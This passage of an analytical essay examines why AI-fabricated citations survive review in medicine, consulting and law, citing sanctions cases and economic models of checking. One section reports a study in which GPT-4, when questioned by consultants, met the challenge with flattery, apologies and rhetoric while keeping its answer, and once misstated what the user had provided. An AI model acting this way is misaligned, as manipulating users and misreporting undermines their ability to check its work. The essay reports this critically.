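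In 48 of the 736 decisions, however, the physician had been right and the system was wrong. When physicians thought no source supported the system's answer, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. Apparent support from a source seems to have persuaded them to abandon correct answers.

The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign convincing sources at random, so the questions that had them may also have been harder. It was also reasonable to be influenced by the sources. On questions that three physicians rated, the system was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw a supporting source and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But these physicians had the sources on the screen and instructions to assess them. A reviewer who sees only a footnote has less information and may trust the footnote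 as much as the physicians trusted the sources.

Another trial found less harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists examined lung tissue with and without AI assistance. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 observations met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. The mammogram researchers chose which suggestions would be wrong, but the pathology model's errors arose naturally, so some probably concerned samples that the pathologists would have misread anyway, which would not count as harm. Even so, the result suggests that we should not assume experts will accept whatever an AI tells them.

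### Asking the model to check itself

A reviewer who doubts a claim may check it with the chatbot that wrote it. *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, by Walsh, describes a study by Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues of consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) who did this. The consultants were using GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's answers.

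When a consultant first questioned the recommendation, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics and comparisons supporting it. If the consultant pushed harder, the replies contained apologies, flattery and promises of transparency, but the conclusion stayed the same. Further questions produced a broader mix of claims to credibility, logical argument and friendly language. In one reply, GPT-4 followed an apology for the confusion with a statement that the consultant had not provided any financial data.

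These consultants had some reason to trust the tool. BCG Henderson Institute's *How People Create and Destroy Value with Gen AI* (2023) reports that around 90% of participants in an experiment with more than 750 BCG consultants did better at creative product development when they used GPT-4. As with the flight simulator, good results on one kind of task may have made it harder to resist bad advice on another.

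*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports that the persuasion study had 244 consultants. The figure of 72 probably counts only those who tried to check the model's answers.

Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the business problem may not have had a correct answer, in which case defending the original recommendation was not necessarily a fault. The first objection is serious because current models may respond quite differently to a challenge. The second has less force for references, because whether a book exists is not a matter of opinion. But the study did not test references, and it is better evidence of how GPT-4 replied than of how often its replies changed a consultant's mind.

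Reviewers don't need to settle this question to check citations. Walsh recommends checking facts outside the chat, and a reviewer who searches a library catalogue or a case database isn't exposed to the chatbot's arguments for its answer.

### Each reviewer relies on the others

The most detailed account of how colleagues rely on one another is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama's *Sanctions Order* (2025). Butler Snow, a law firm with more than a hundred lawyers, was defending a former head of the state's prison system against a prisoner's lawsuit. In May 2025 it filed two motions containing five false citations from ChatGPT. The prisoner's lawyers noticed, and the judge made the firm's lawyers explain themselves. The order describes what each of them had done.

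William Cranford drafted both motions and sent them to his supervisors, Matthew Reeves and William Lunsford. Reeves, a partner, wanted cases to support two fairly routine points, so he asked ChatGPT for some and added them without looking them up. He returned his changes to the second motion at about 2:45 on a Sunday morning. Cranford checked Reeves's additions for grammar and typos but not for accuracy, and told the judge that he did not normally check citations his supervisors had added.

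Lunsford, who led the practice group, did not review the first motion. He scanned the second that Sunday evening, looking mainly at the facts and the bold headings, and replied within about fifteen minutes. He said he would have read it in more detail if he had been the only reviewer, but Reeves had already reviewed it. Cranford then signed and filed it.

At Butler Snow, Reeves, the more senior lawyer, added the false citations while reviewing Cranford's drafts, and Cranford did not think it was his job to look for them. The traditional check by a junior lawyer and then a senior one works best when the errors come from the junior lawyer.

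Cranford and Lunsford had some reason to trust the citations Reeves added. Lunsford said that in more than a decade of working with Reeves he had never known him to add a citation without validating it. When the two partners added authorities to a draft, they usually took them from earlier briefs, so they already knew the cases existed. Cranford and Lunsford relied on that habit and did not know that Reeves had used a different source this time. The firm's policy required written permission from a practice group leader before anyone used ChatGPT for legal research, but Lunsford had never received a request. ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers* reports that the judge removed the three lawyers from the case but did not sanction the firm, which she found had "acted reasonably" in trying to prevent such misconduct.

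This sort of reliance can remove most of the benefit of a second reviewer. Suppose that each reviewer catches 70% of the errors in whatever they check, and that their misses are unrelated. One reviewer who checks everything leaves 30% of the errors. If a second reviewer also checks everything, 9% remain. But if the second reviewer trusts the first and checks only a fifth of the items, they catch just 14% of the errors the first one missed. About 26% of the original errors then remain, which is hardly better than having one reviewer.

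If both reviewers relax, they can catch fewer errors together than one reviewer would alone. The table gives other combinations, still assuming that a reviewer catches 70% of the errors in the items they check.

| Who checks what | Errors that get through |
|---|---|
| One reviewer checks everything | 30% |
| Two reviewers check everything and miss unrelated errors | 9% |
| Two reviewers check everything but miss the same errors | 30% |
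| The first checks everything, the second a random fifth | 26% |
| Each checks a random half | 42% |

If each reviewer checks less than about 65% of the items, the client would be better off with one person who checks them all.

The 70% figure is illustrative and may be too high. If each reviewer caught 29% of the errors, as reviewers did on the first BMJ paper, two independent reviewers would miss about half. The third row of the table is realistic. If neither reviewer opens the cited sources, both will tend to overlook the same misrepresented ones, and a third reviewer who works the same way will not help much.

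There is experimental evidence that people relax in groups, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites Harkins and Szymanski (1989), who asked people to watch for brief flashes on a computer screen. Groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

Errors can also go unnoticed when firms divide the work. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California insurance dispute, K&L Gates, a firm with more than 1,000 lawyers, and the smaller firm Ellis George represented the plaintiff. An Ellis George lawyer used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to K&L Gates, whose lawyers put the material into a brief. They did not know that it came from AI, and did not ask. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations, according to the sanctions order issued by a retired judge for the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025). About nine of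 the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited authorities did not exist.

K&L Gates's response to a warning is harder to excuse. The retired judge, Michael Wilner, emailed its lawyers to say that he could not confirm two of the citations. They sent back a revised brief the same day with those two removed and about half a dozen AI errors still in it. They had fixed only what he pointed out, when his email should have prompted them to check all the research. Sullivan & Cromwell did better, since it reread its other filings after learning of the errors in one.

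### When there is no second reviewer

Many lawyers have no colleague to rely on. In October 2025, for *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn looked up the size of the 129 law firms involved in 114 US cases from Charlotin's database. In each case, a lawyer's filing contained errors that AI had caused or was suspected of causing. Some cases involved more than one firm.

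Of these, 65 were solo practices and 51 had 2 to 25 lawyers, together making up 90% of the firms. Eleven were larger, including Butler Snow and K&L Gates, and the other two were government offices. Some of the sizes are guesses, for example where a lawyer had no website and the firm's name suggested a solo practice.

A solo practitioner writes, reviews and signs the brief. Anyone who has just written a brief knows what each citation is supposed to support and will find it hard to notice when it doesn't. Pfefferkorn also mentions heavy caseloads, lack of support staff, and health or family problems, all of which make AI more attractive and leave less time to check its output. A firm of ten lawyers could have one lawyer check another's citations, so at most the solo half of the sample certainly lacked a second reviewer.

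The 90% figure does not show that small firms make these errors at a higher rate. Pfefferkorn describes the US legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so they would account for many of the cases even if every firm had the same error rate. Comparing the rates would require knowing how many filings firms of each size make and how many of those involve AI.

### What the known failures leave out

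Outsiders rarely see successful checks. If a reviewer finds an invented case in a draft and deletes it, no court writes an opinion about it and Charlotin has nothing to add to his database. The known failures therefore show how internal review can go wrong, but not how often. To calculate the failure rate, a firm would have to count both the false citations in its drafts and those that remained after review.

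Butler Snow provided something close to the second number. After the errors came to light, its lawyers checked every citation in 40 federal cases in which the lawyers involved had made filings since April 2023. The firm also paid another large firm, Morgan Lewis, to repeat the work independently. A team of 28 Morgan Lewis lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings. They found no other fabricated citations and no real sources cited for unrelated points. Counting the five known errors, about 0.2% of the citations were false.

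There may have been almost nothing for the firm's reviewers to catch, so that low rate is little evidence of how good their review was, even if it makes the errors look like an isolated lapse. Reeves told the court that he had used a public chatbot to find citations only for these two motions, and the other four lawyers said they had never done so. If that is right, ChatGPT's citations were subject to the group's internal review twice, and it missed false ones both times.

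## Why checking often does not pay the producer

A producer can catch fabricated citations by paying somebody to look up the sources. Yet Deloitte, Sullivan & Cromwell and Butler Snow all delivered documents whose citations nobody had checked properly. Part of the reason may be financial, since a producer pays to check every document but loses money on an error only if somebody finds it.

### When a check pays for itself

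Suppose that checking every reference in a report costs c. Let p be the chance that the draft contains a serious error, and r the share of such errors that the check removes. The detection probability, q, is the chance that an outsider later finds an error left in the document, and L is what the producer then loses. Without a check, the producer can expect to lose p × q × L. The check removes a share r of that loss, so it pays when:

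c < p × r × q × L

Deloitte refunded A$97,587 over its report for the Australian employment department. That is the only real figure in this estimate, and the other inputs are assumptions. If the report has 140 references, each takes ten minutes to check and staff time costs A$250 an hour, then c is about A$5,800. If the check removes 90% of serious errors and the draft has an even chance of containing one, then p × r × L is about A$43,900, and checking pays once q exceeds about 13%.

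If a producer instead believes that p is only 5%, p × r × L is about A$4,400, so the check loses money even if outsiders are certain to find any error. The table shows how high q must be for the check to pay under different beliefs, first for the refund Deloitte paid and then for a refund of the whole reported fee.

| Producer's belief about p | Loss of A$97,587 | Loss of A$440,000 |
|---|---|---|
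| 50% | 13% | 3% |
| 20% | 33% | 7% |
| 5% | Never pays | 29% |
| 1% | Never pays | Never pays |

Because the inputs are multiplied together, underestimating p by a factor of ten distorts the decision as much as cutting the penalty to a tenth. It is easy to underestimate p when working habits change. At Butler Snow, two lawyers assumed a low p for a colleague's citations, which was reasonable for those he took from earlier briefs but badly wrong for those he got from ChatGPT. A larger fine would have made little difference, because the two lawyers thought there was nothing to find.

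Under the model, a cost-conscious producer will probably check that each source exists but not read it, which removes invented sources but leaves misrepresented ones. Suppose that confirming a source exists takes two minutes, and that doing this for all 140 references removes half of the serious errors. With p at 50% and the smaller loss, this check pays once q exceeds about 5%. Spending the other eight minutes reading each source removes a further 40% of the errors, but pays only if q exceeds about 24%. Outsiders are also probably less likely to discover a misrepresented source, since they have to read it too.

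Many professionals check their sources because they think they should, whether or not it pays. The model leaves out that sense of duty, the harm a bad report does to the client and everyone else affected by it, and the cost of repairing the errors that a check finds. But it shows when a conscientious employee would have to act against the employer's short-term financial interest.

### The person who checks and the firm that benefits

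A check that would benefit the firm may not benefit the employee who has to do it. A junior consultant who stops to check 140 references in a report due the next morning will miss the deadline, and the boss will notice immediately. An error in the references may be found months later or never, and it will embarrass the partner whose name is on the report more than the junior who typed the footnote.

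The firm's incentive to check also depends on how the client pays. Every hour of checking reduces the firm's profit under a fixed fee, but the client pays for the checking if the firm bills by the hour, although some clients will object. Axios notes that double-checking AI output can use up the hours the tool saved. A firm that has cut its price because of AI may therefore have no money left for review.

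The economist Bengt Holmström analysed a general version of this problem in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). When people share the proceeds of joint work and nobody can observe each person's contribution, anyone who puts in extra effort receives only part of the benefit. Suppose ten partners split a firm's profits equally, and one considers spending A$5,800 worth of unpaid time checking the report. If p and q are both 50%, the check saves the firm about A$22,000 on average, but the partner's share is only about A$2,200, so the partner is better off leaving the check to somebody else.

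In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) reach a similar result for an employee who decides whether to hand a task to AI and how hard to check the output. In their illustrative example, the employer gains 14 units from a success and loses 12 from a failure, while the employee gains 8 and loses 6. Turning a failure into a success is therefore worth 26 units to the employer and 14 to the employee. The employee also bears the full effort of checking, while the employer counts only 30% of it.

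Some employees in this model skip checks that the employer would want, even though they aren't lazy and don't overestimate the AI. A slight difference in the ability to spot errors can move an employee from checking to not checking at all. A more accurate AI can leave the employer worse off if these employees respond by delegating more and checking less. These results are theoretical, so they show how the conflict can arise but don't measure how common it is.

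There is a little evidence that employees respond to whether anyone is looking. Axios mentions research from March 2026 on service workers who failed to check AI-generated content, mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. In the model's terms, q was low inside the organisation as well as outside it.

Courts can change these incentives by choosing whom to penalise. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two but spared the local lawyer, who said he had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for it. Sparing him may have been fair, but if a late draft excuses the last person to handle it, that person has less reason to insist on getting it earlier.

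A lawyer who must pay a fine personally, or who could lose the right to practise, may have more reason to check than the firm does. But checking takes time, and Liu and colleagues found that some lawyers told courts they had not checked AI-generated citations carefully because they lacked time.

### Clients who cannot tell, or would rather not know

Clients could solve much of this problem by hiring only producers who check their work, but they would need a way to tell which producers do. Economists call a service a credence good if the buyer cannot judge its quality well even after receiving it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the category in 1973. A driver whose car runs well after a repair, for example, may never learn whether the mechanic replaced a part that was still good.

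In *Three Ceilings*, Bauer (2026) applies the idea to expert services that use AI. He draws on a framework by Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer (2006) in which two protections matter most. Liability makes the expert answer for a service that does not solve the client's problem, and verifiability lets the client confirm what service the expert provided. Both are usually weak in commissioned reports. If a welfare reform fails, the ministry will struggle to prove that the consultant's advice was the cause, and a finished report looks the same whether or not anybody opened the sources.

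References are a partial exception because the client can look them up. A fabricated citation is one of the few defects in an expert report that a non-expert can prove conclusively, so inability does not explain why so many clients do not check.

Clients may not check a report because they have paid somebody else to be careful. Finding an error also creates work and embarrassment for the official who commissioned the report, who may have to delay a decision, dispute an invoice and explain the choice of supplier. Some clients want a report mainly to support a decision they have already made, and they gain little by discovering that the support is weak. These motives are hard to document because few officials would admit to them, but they would make the client a poor substitute for internal review even where checking takes little effort.

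A client could instead demand a promise of compensation. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, calculates that if each failure costs the client A$100,000 and the client can prove only half of all failures, the producer must promise A$200,000 for each proven failure to cover the client's loss on average. American courts generally enforce an agreed sum only if it is reasonable in relation to the loss, so they may not enforce a promise of twice the loss. English courts are more permissive.

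The producer must also be able to pay for its errors. Bauer notes that some insurers began excluding generative AI from their cover in January 2026. An exclusion gives a wealthy producer more reason to check, because it would have to pay for errors itself, but gives less reason to a firm with few assets to lose.

### What producers have lost

Court penalties are the best-documented losses. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) uses Charlotin's database to count 524 US cases in 2025, including those of people representing themselves. Courts imposed monetary sanctions in 97 of them. The most common range was $1,000 to $5,000, with 37 cases, and four sanctions exceeded $50,000.

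A fine in the usual range does little to justify a check. Checking a brief with 20 citations costs $1,000 if each citation takes ten minutes at $300 an hour. If p is 50% and r is 90%, a $3,000 fine makes the check worthwhile only when q exceeds 74%, even if every discovery leads to a fine. If fines follow in only 97 of 524 cases, the fine doesn't justify the check by itself even if q is 100%.

The larger losses tend to come from paying the other side's lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that opponents have realized they can claim for the time they spend contesting a filing with false citations. An opponent who overlooked the errors may not recover its fees. Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions* and UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describe two of the most expensive cases. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge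 Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* covers another, in which the lawyer also lost the right to represent the plaintiffs.

The strongest statement by an appeals court came in March 2026 from the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Tennessee and three other states. In *Whiting v. City of Athens* (Bush, 2026), a three-judge panel found more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations of fact in two lawyers' briefs. The court fined each lawyer $15,000, partly because the misconduct extended across three appeals and smaller fines had "plainly been inadequate".

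The judges had ordered the two lawyers, Irion and Egli, to say whether they used generative AI and how they had checked the citations. The lawyers did not answer, arguing that the order was void because no judge had signed it. LawSites points out that the court made no express finding that AI produced the errors, so the case is good evidence of the consequences false citations can have but weaker evidence about AI. It is also unusual, because both lawyers had earlier disciplinary records for lack of candour and defied the court's order.

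The table combines these cases with some ordinary fines, including those in Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) and NYSBA's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era*. Amounts are in US dollars except Deloitte's.

| Producer | Documented loss | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, 2025 | Refunded A$97,587 and replaced the published report | The department's released letters |
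| Two lawyers, Delaware | $3,000 sanctions | Law360 |
| One lawyer, Pennsylvania, 2026 | $4,000 to a nonprofit legal service | Bloomberg Law |
| Two lawyers and their firm, *Mata v. Avianca*, 2023 | $5,000 penalty | Vaquill AI |
| Defence lawyer, New York appeal | $5,000 sanction | NYSBA |
| One lawyer, Massachusetts | Up to $10,000 in the opponent's costs; barred from representing the plaintiffs | Law360 |
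| Law firm and one partner, Illinois | $59,500 to the opposing law firm | Bloomberg Law |
| Florida case | More than $85,000 in fees and a disciplinary referral | UIC Law Library |
| Two lawyers, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon, 2025–26 | $110,204, made up of a $15,500 penalty and the opponent's fees | Vaquill AI |
| Two lawyers, *Whiting v. City of Athens*, 2026 | $15,000 each, the opponents' reasonable legal fees for three appeals and double costs | Bush |

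Large awards get more news coverage, so the table makes penalties look heavier than they usually are. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* (2026) puts total court penalties at about $145,000 for the first quarter of 2026. UIC Law Library counted more than 220 federal cases in the same quarter. If both figures cover the same courts, which they may not, the average penalty was less than $660 per case.

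Only one row in the table concerns a consultancy. Court orders are normally public, but a consultancy can settle with an unhappy client in private, so there may be other refunds that went unreported. Some losses also fall on the client instead of the producer. In *Couvrette* the judge dismissed the claims as well, which hurt the client whose lawyers had made the errors.

### Whether penalties deter

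Cao (2026) argues in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* that lawyers still check AI-written briefs before filing because sanctions, malpractice claims and damage to reputation raise the stakes. In Cao's model, which resembles the one above, inspecting work is worthwhile when the reliability of the inspection, multiplied by the value at stake, exceeds the cost of inspecting. Cao cites court sanctions and orders requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI, but does not measure how many lawyers check.

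The main evidence against this view is that cases and sanctions have risen together. Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) shows US decisions involving lawyers increasing every year. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) recalls hoping in 2023 that publicity about the first famous case would "inoculate" other lawyers, and calls the hope naive. Pfefferkorn told Bloomberg Law that it might take a "ruinous" fine to get lawyers' attention. Judge Bush treated the continuous stream of cases as proof that smaller fines had failed.

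That inference is too quick, because the number of recorded cases depends on how many filings involve AI and how often somebody notices an error, as well as on the error rate. Suppose that lawyers filed ten times as many AI-assisted documents in 2025 as in 2024, and that outsiders became twice as likely to notice an error. If lawyers had taken no more care than before, the 14 decisions that Vaquill AI counted for 2024 would have become 280 in 2025. The actual figure was 207, so under these assumptions the error rate would have fallen by about a quarter. The assumed increases are invented, and nobody has the real numbers, but both AI use and scrutiny certainly grew.

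The threat to an individual filer also may not have increased. By Langham's count, courts imposed monetary sanctions in 97 of 524 cases (19%) in 2025 and in 58 of 668 cases (9%) in 2026, as of 27 July. Disciplinary referrals fell from 11% of cases to 3%. Langham describes a crackdown, and there are more sanctions than in the early years, but a filer caught in 2026 was less likely to receive a monetary sanction than one caught in 2025. Some of the 2026 cases may still lead to sanctions, which would narrow the gap. Self-represented people made up about 60% of filers in both years, so a change in their share does not explain it.

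Robert reports that worldwide cases fell in 2026. Successful deterrence could explain the fall, but Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools. In the checking model, better tools reduce p, so producers make fewer errors but also gain less by looking for the ones that remain.

Comparing similar courts with different penalties would be more informative than counting cases over time, but it would require consistent records. Bloomberg Law's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* notes that the US judiciary does not report these sanctions centrally. It is still unclear whether larger sanctions deter. Liu and colleagues' narrower criticism, that courts apply sanctions unevenly and only after the damage is done, does not depend on the answer.

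### Reputation

A well-known firm has more to lose than a refund. If Deloitte believed p was 5% and q was 10%, the full check would pay only if L were at least A$1.3 million. No court fine in the table comes close to that, but the profit on a few lost government contracts might. On this argument, large producers will check their own work because their reputations are worth so much, and outsiders need to catch only a few errors to keep them careful.

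Some evidence suggests that a damaged reputation follows a lawyer into later cases. AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle* describes how Michael Morgan, of the firm Morgan & Morgan, asked to appear in a court where he did not normally practise. The judge counted against him a 2025 sanction from Wyoming, imposed for motions that cited eight cases made up by the firm's own AI platform. The judge wrote that Morgan had not shown he had learned from his mistakes. In *Whiting*, Bush wrote that the court must now independently verify everything Irion and Egli write, and that their clients' cases will meet with scepticism.

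Judges read lawyers' work closely and publish what they find, but a consultancy's next client may never hear about an error in a report for somebody else. A client who does hear may not know what it implies about the firm's other work. If several of the big firms have had similar scandals, a client gains little by switching between them. Sullivan & Cromwell kept its client in the Prince Group case after admitting to dozens of errors, perhaps because replacing the firm in the middle of an emergency would have been worse for the client.

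A firm's good reputation can even make its errors less likely to be discovered. Clients hire famous firms partly to avoid checking the work themselves, and the more they trust a firm, the less likely they are to look up its footnotes. The firm therefore runs little risk of losing its reputation, however valuable it is. Employees may also take this risk less seriously, because they can leave before an error is found, while the firm's name stays on the report.

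### Cheap drafting and expensive checking

When one firm can produce a report in a day with AI, its competitors face pressure to do the same. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) study an economy in which AI makes work much cheaper to produce but humans still have to verify it. They assume that the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and knowledge grow. They write the cost of verification as w × t / S, where w is an expert's wage, t is the time until the true outcome is known, and S is the expert's accumulated experience.

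In this theory, a firm has a verification budget, the most it will pay to make a task safe. If AI costs less than human labour but verification costs more than the budget, the firm has reason to use the AI's work unchecked. Catalini and colleagues place corporate strategy and economic policy among the fields where verification is usually too expensive, because years pass before anybody knows whether the advice was good. Much of what consultancies sell is advice of this kind, although they can check the footnotes in their reports quickly and cheaply by opening the sources.

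Catalini and colleagues also explain why firms would verify too little even if they calculated correctly. A firm that invests in verification pays the whole cost, but the tools, precedents and knowledge it creates also help others. It will add effort only until the next hour costs more than it saves the firm. If the firm bears only a fraction of the harm its errors cause, it counts only that fraction of the benefit and stops too early, and its effort approaches zero as the fraction does.

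The Deloitte figures illustrate how small the producer's share of the loss can be. Suppose a worthless report wastes the client's entire A$440,000, and outsiders have a 50% chance of discovering this. If the producer refunds A$97,587 when they do, it can expect to bear about 11% of the loss. This estimate excludes any damage to the producer's reputation, which would raise its share, and harm to people affected by decisions based on the report, which would lower it.

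Catalini and colleagues predict a lemons market, named after the slang for a bad used car. Buyers who cannot tell checked work from unchecked work will not pay extra for checking, so careful producers lose business to cheaper ones. The paper does not measure how far this has happened in law or consulting. Catalini and colleagues expect the opposite where errors are expensive for the firm, which then has reason to spend more on verification and hire experts.

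The assumption that verification depends on scarce experts applies more to a consultancy's conclusions than to its bibliography. At two minutes per reference, looking up all 140 references in the Deloitte example would cost less than A$1,200, or about 0.3% of the reported fee.

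## How opposing lawyers and judges find errors in court filings

In a lawsuit, each side pays its lawyers to find weaknesses in the other side's brief. An invented case is an especially damaging weakness, so those lawyers have a reason to check the citations. The judge then has to rule, usually with written reasons, so the judge or a clerk may look up the same case. A consultant's report to a ministry has no opposing lawyers or judge to check it.

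Legal citations are also easy to disprove, because anyone can open the cited volume to the cited page and see whether the case is there. If a federal decision is missing from that page, the likely explanations are a typing mistake or an invented case, whereas a library might lack an obscure book for innocent reasons.

### The discovery in *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had struck his knee during a flight. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had sued too late. His lawyers replied on 1 March that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit, and cited cases that ChatGPT had supplied. *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, the sanctions opinion from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, gives a nearly day-by-day account of what followed.

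Avianca's lawyers took two weeks to respond. In a five-page reply, they said they could not locate most of the cited cases and that the few they had found did not support Mata's argument. They listed seven of the missing decisions by name and citation, but only implied that the cases did not exist.

Judge Kevin Castel's court ran its own search and could not find several of the cases either. On 11 and 12 April, Castel ordered Peter LoDuca, the lawyer who had signed the filing, to produce copies of nine decisions. Such an order is a good test because a lawyer who has read a real case can produce a copy in minutes.

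LoDuca's colleague Steven Schwartz had done the research. Schwartz went back to ChatGPT's output and compiled what looked like excerpts from eight of the decisions. LoDuca signed the covering affidavit and filed it on 25 April. In the excerpt from *Varghese*, one of the supposed decisions, a widow sues over a man's death, and then a different man complains that an airline denied him boarding on an overbooked flight. The clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided *Varghese* confirmed that it was not a real ruling. The volume and page number cited for it belonged to another case, *J.D. v. Azar*.

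On 4 May Castel issued an order to show cause, which requires someone to explain why the court should not punish them. The lawyers first admitted on 25 May that ChatGPT had made up the cases. Castel questioned them under oath on 8 June and imposed the $5,000 penalty later that month.

Avianca's lawyers found the problem within 14 days, but it took another 71 days for the court to get an admission. Judge Castel wrote that things would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem after Avianca's reply or his April orders. Schwartz testified that he had searched for *Varghese* and couldn't find it, but assumed ChatGPT had got it from somewhere.

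Other lawyers have responded similarly when challenged. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Defense Counsel Estimated That 90% of the Citations He Used Were Accurate* (2026) describes a New York appeal, *Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier*, in which the bank's lawyers identified six non-existent cases and asked for sanctions. The other side called them citation or formatting errors. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark dispute, opposing lawyers found 13 fake citations and eight real cases with made-up quotations. According to NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, the lawyer responsible still used flawed research methods and failed to check citations afterward.

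### Opponents who never looked

Opposing lawyers may not read the cited cases if they can win without doing so. In the California Court of Appeal's *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025), Sylvia Noland was appealing after losing a dispute about pay. Her lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, drafted the briefs, had ChatGPT "enhance" them, ran the results through other AI tools to look for errors, and filed them without reading the enhanced versions. In the opening brief, 21 of the 23 quotations from cases were fabricated. Most of the cases were real, so confirming only that they existed would have revealed little.

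The opposing lawyers answered Noland's arguments but apparently didn't notice the errors in the brief until the court ordered Mostafavi to explain himself. They may not have needed to check the cases it cited. One of Noland's main arguments was that the trial judge could not consider a second request to decide the case without a trial, but California's Supreme Court had ruled in 2005 that judges can. The brief quoted *Schimmel v. Levin* on this subject, although that opinion never mentions it. A lawyer who knew about the 2005 ruling would have had little reason to read *Schimmel*.

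The appeal judges did read the cases. They fined Mostafavi $10,000, payable to the court, but refused to make him pay the other side's legal fees because the opposing lawyers had not alerted the court to the fabrications and had not filed a declaration stating their fees. Commentators have focused on the failure to alert the court, though the missing declaration might have been enough on its own to defeat the request.

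In *Landberg v. City of New York*, appeal judges found errors that two sets of opposing lawyers had missed. Judith Landberg had sued the city and the owner of the adjoining property after tripping on a loose brick in a pavement. While preparing for the hearing in May 2026, the judges found three apparently fictitious cases in her lawyer's brief and ten others that it seemed to misrepresent. 404 Media's *Watch These Judges Rip Into Lawyers For Citing Cases That Don't Exist* describes how they questioned everyone in the room. The property owner's lawyer said he had not noticed that a legal principle in the brief was wrong. The city's lawyer had read the brief but concentrated on a separate issue that mattered to the city.

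Justice Hector LaSalle said that after seeing the brief, he turned to the opponents' papers expecting them to mention the problem. So the judges were expecting the opponents to catch errors first, while each opponent was reading only for its own client's issue. Something similar happened at Butler Snow, where each reviewer assumed that somebody else had dealt with the citations, but here the readers worked for different organisations.

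Both defendants won anyway. Flanagan (2026) reports in *Courts in New York Continue to Crack Down on Attorneys’ Faulty Reliance* that the court fined Landberg's lawyer $8,000 and his firm $2,500. The court criticised the opposing lawyers in writing but did not sanction them.

In *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minnesota case from November 2025, Judge Laurie Miller discovered only after the hearing that one side had cited invented cases. She found them when she looked up the key authorities to see whether she agreed with the lawyers' reading of them. The opposing lawyer admitted that he had not reviewed the cases his opponent cited. Miller found this "troubling", though not sanctionable, and wrote that the court should not be "the last line of defense".

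The city had an even easier opportunity to catch fake citations in *Elizondo v. City of Laredo*. Bloomberg Law reports that the plaintiff's brief cited only one real case, which the other side had supplied. Judge Marina Garcia Marmolejo, whose Texas court is among the busiest in the country, wrote that the city could have flagged the fictitious citations in a reply. Judge Sharion Aycock in Mississippi later quoted her when making the same complaint in *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District*.

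Government lawyers have missed errors too. In *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, decided in June 2026, a federal appeals court found that about half the cases cited in a brief either did not exist or were not decisions of the court named. According to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*, the judges asked the government's lawyer whether the government should have noticed, and indicated that the government's own brief would have been stronger if it had. Opposing lawyers can also be using AI themselves. In a case covered by Amir (2026) in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*, the judge removed the lawyers after learning that both sides had used it.

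### Who finds the errors first

Charlotin's database has no column for who found the error, and Pfefferkorn's study of 114 of its cases does not classify them that way either.

A hand count of 15 US cases gives a rough idea of who first points out false citations in lawyers' filings. In each case, the court's order or a published account indicates who did. The count excludes expert witnesses and people representing themselves. The cases are prominent and have a clear record, but they are not a random sample.

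| Who raised the errors first | Cases |
|---|---|
| Opposing lawyers (6) | *Mata*; *LeTennier*; *Flycatcher*; Butler Snow's prison case; Sullivan & Cromwell's Prince Group motion; an Illinois case that ended in a $59,500 award |
| The court (9) | *Noland*; *Landberg*; *Nuvola*; *Elizondo*; *Billups*; *Perez-Castillo*; *Lacey v. State Farm*; a New York case before Judge Lee Dunst; the Delaware case in which local counsel escaped a fine |

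The courts' lead over opposing lawyers is probably misleading. Six of the nine cases in which courts found the errors, from *Noland* to *Perez-Castillo* in the table, attracted attention partly because the opponent had missed them. Without those six, opponents found the errors in six cases and courts in three. That fits Bloomberg Law's description that opposing lawyers often point out hallucinated cases and judges sometimes discover them. A reliable figure would require drawing lawyers' cases at random from Charlotin's database and reading each order.

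The count does not distinguish judges from their clerks, because orders typically say that "the court" could not find a case, and a clerk may have done the searching.

Even a random sample would include only errors that somebody found. It could show that opponents found most of them, but not that a typical opponent checks. The six misses are useful here because in each, an opponent had the false brief and time to answer it but did not tell the court.

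### Whether to check every citation

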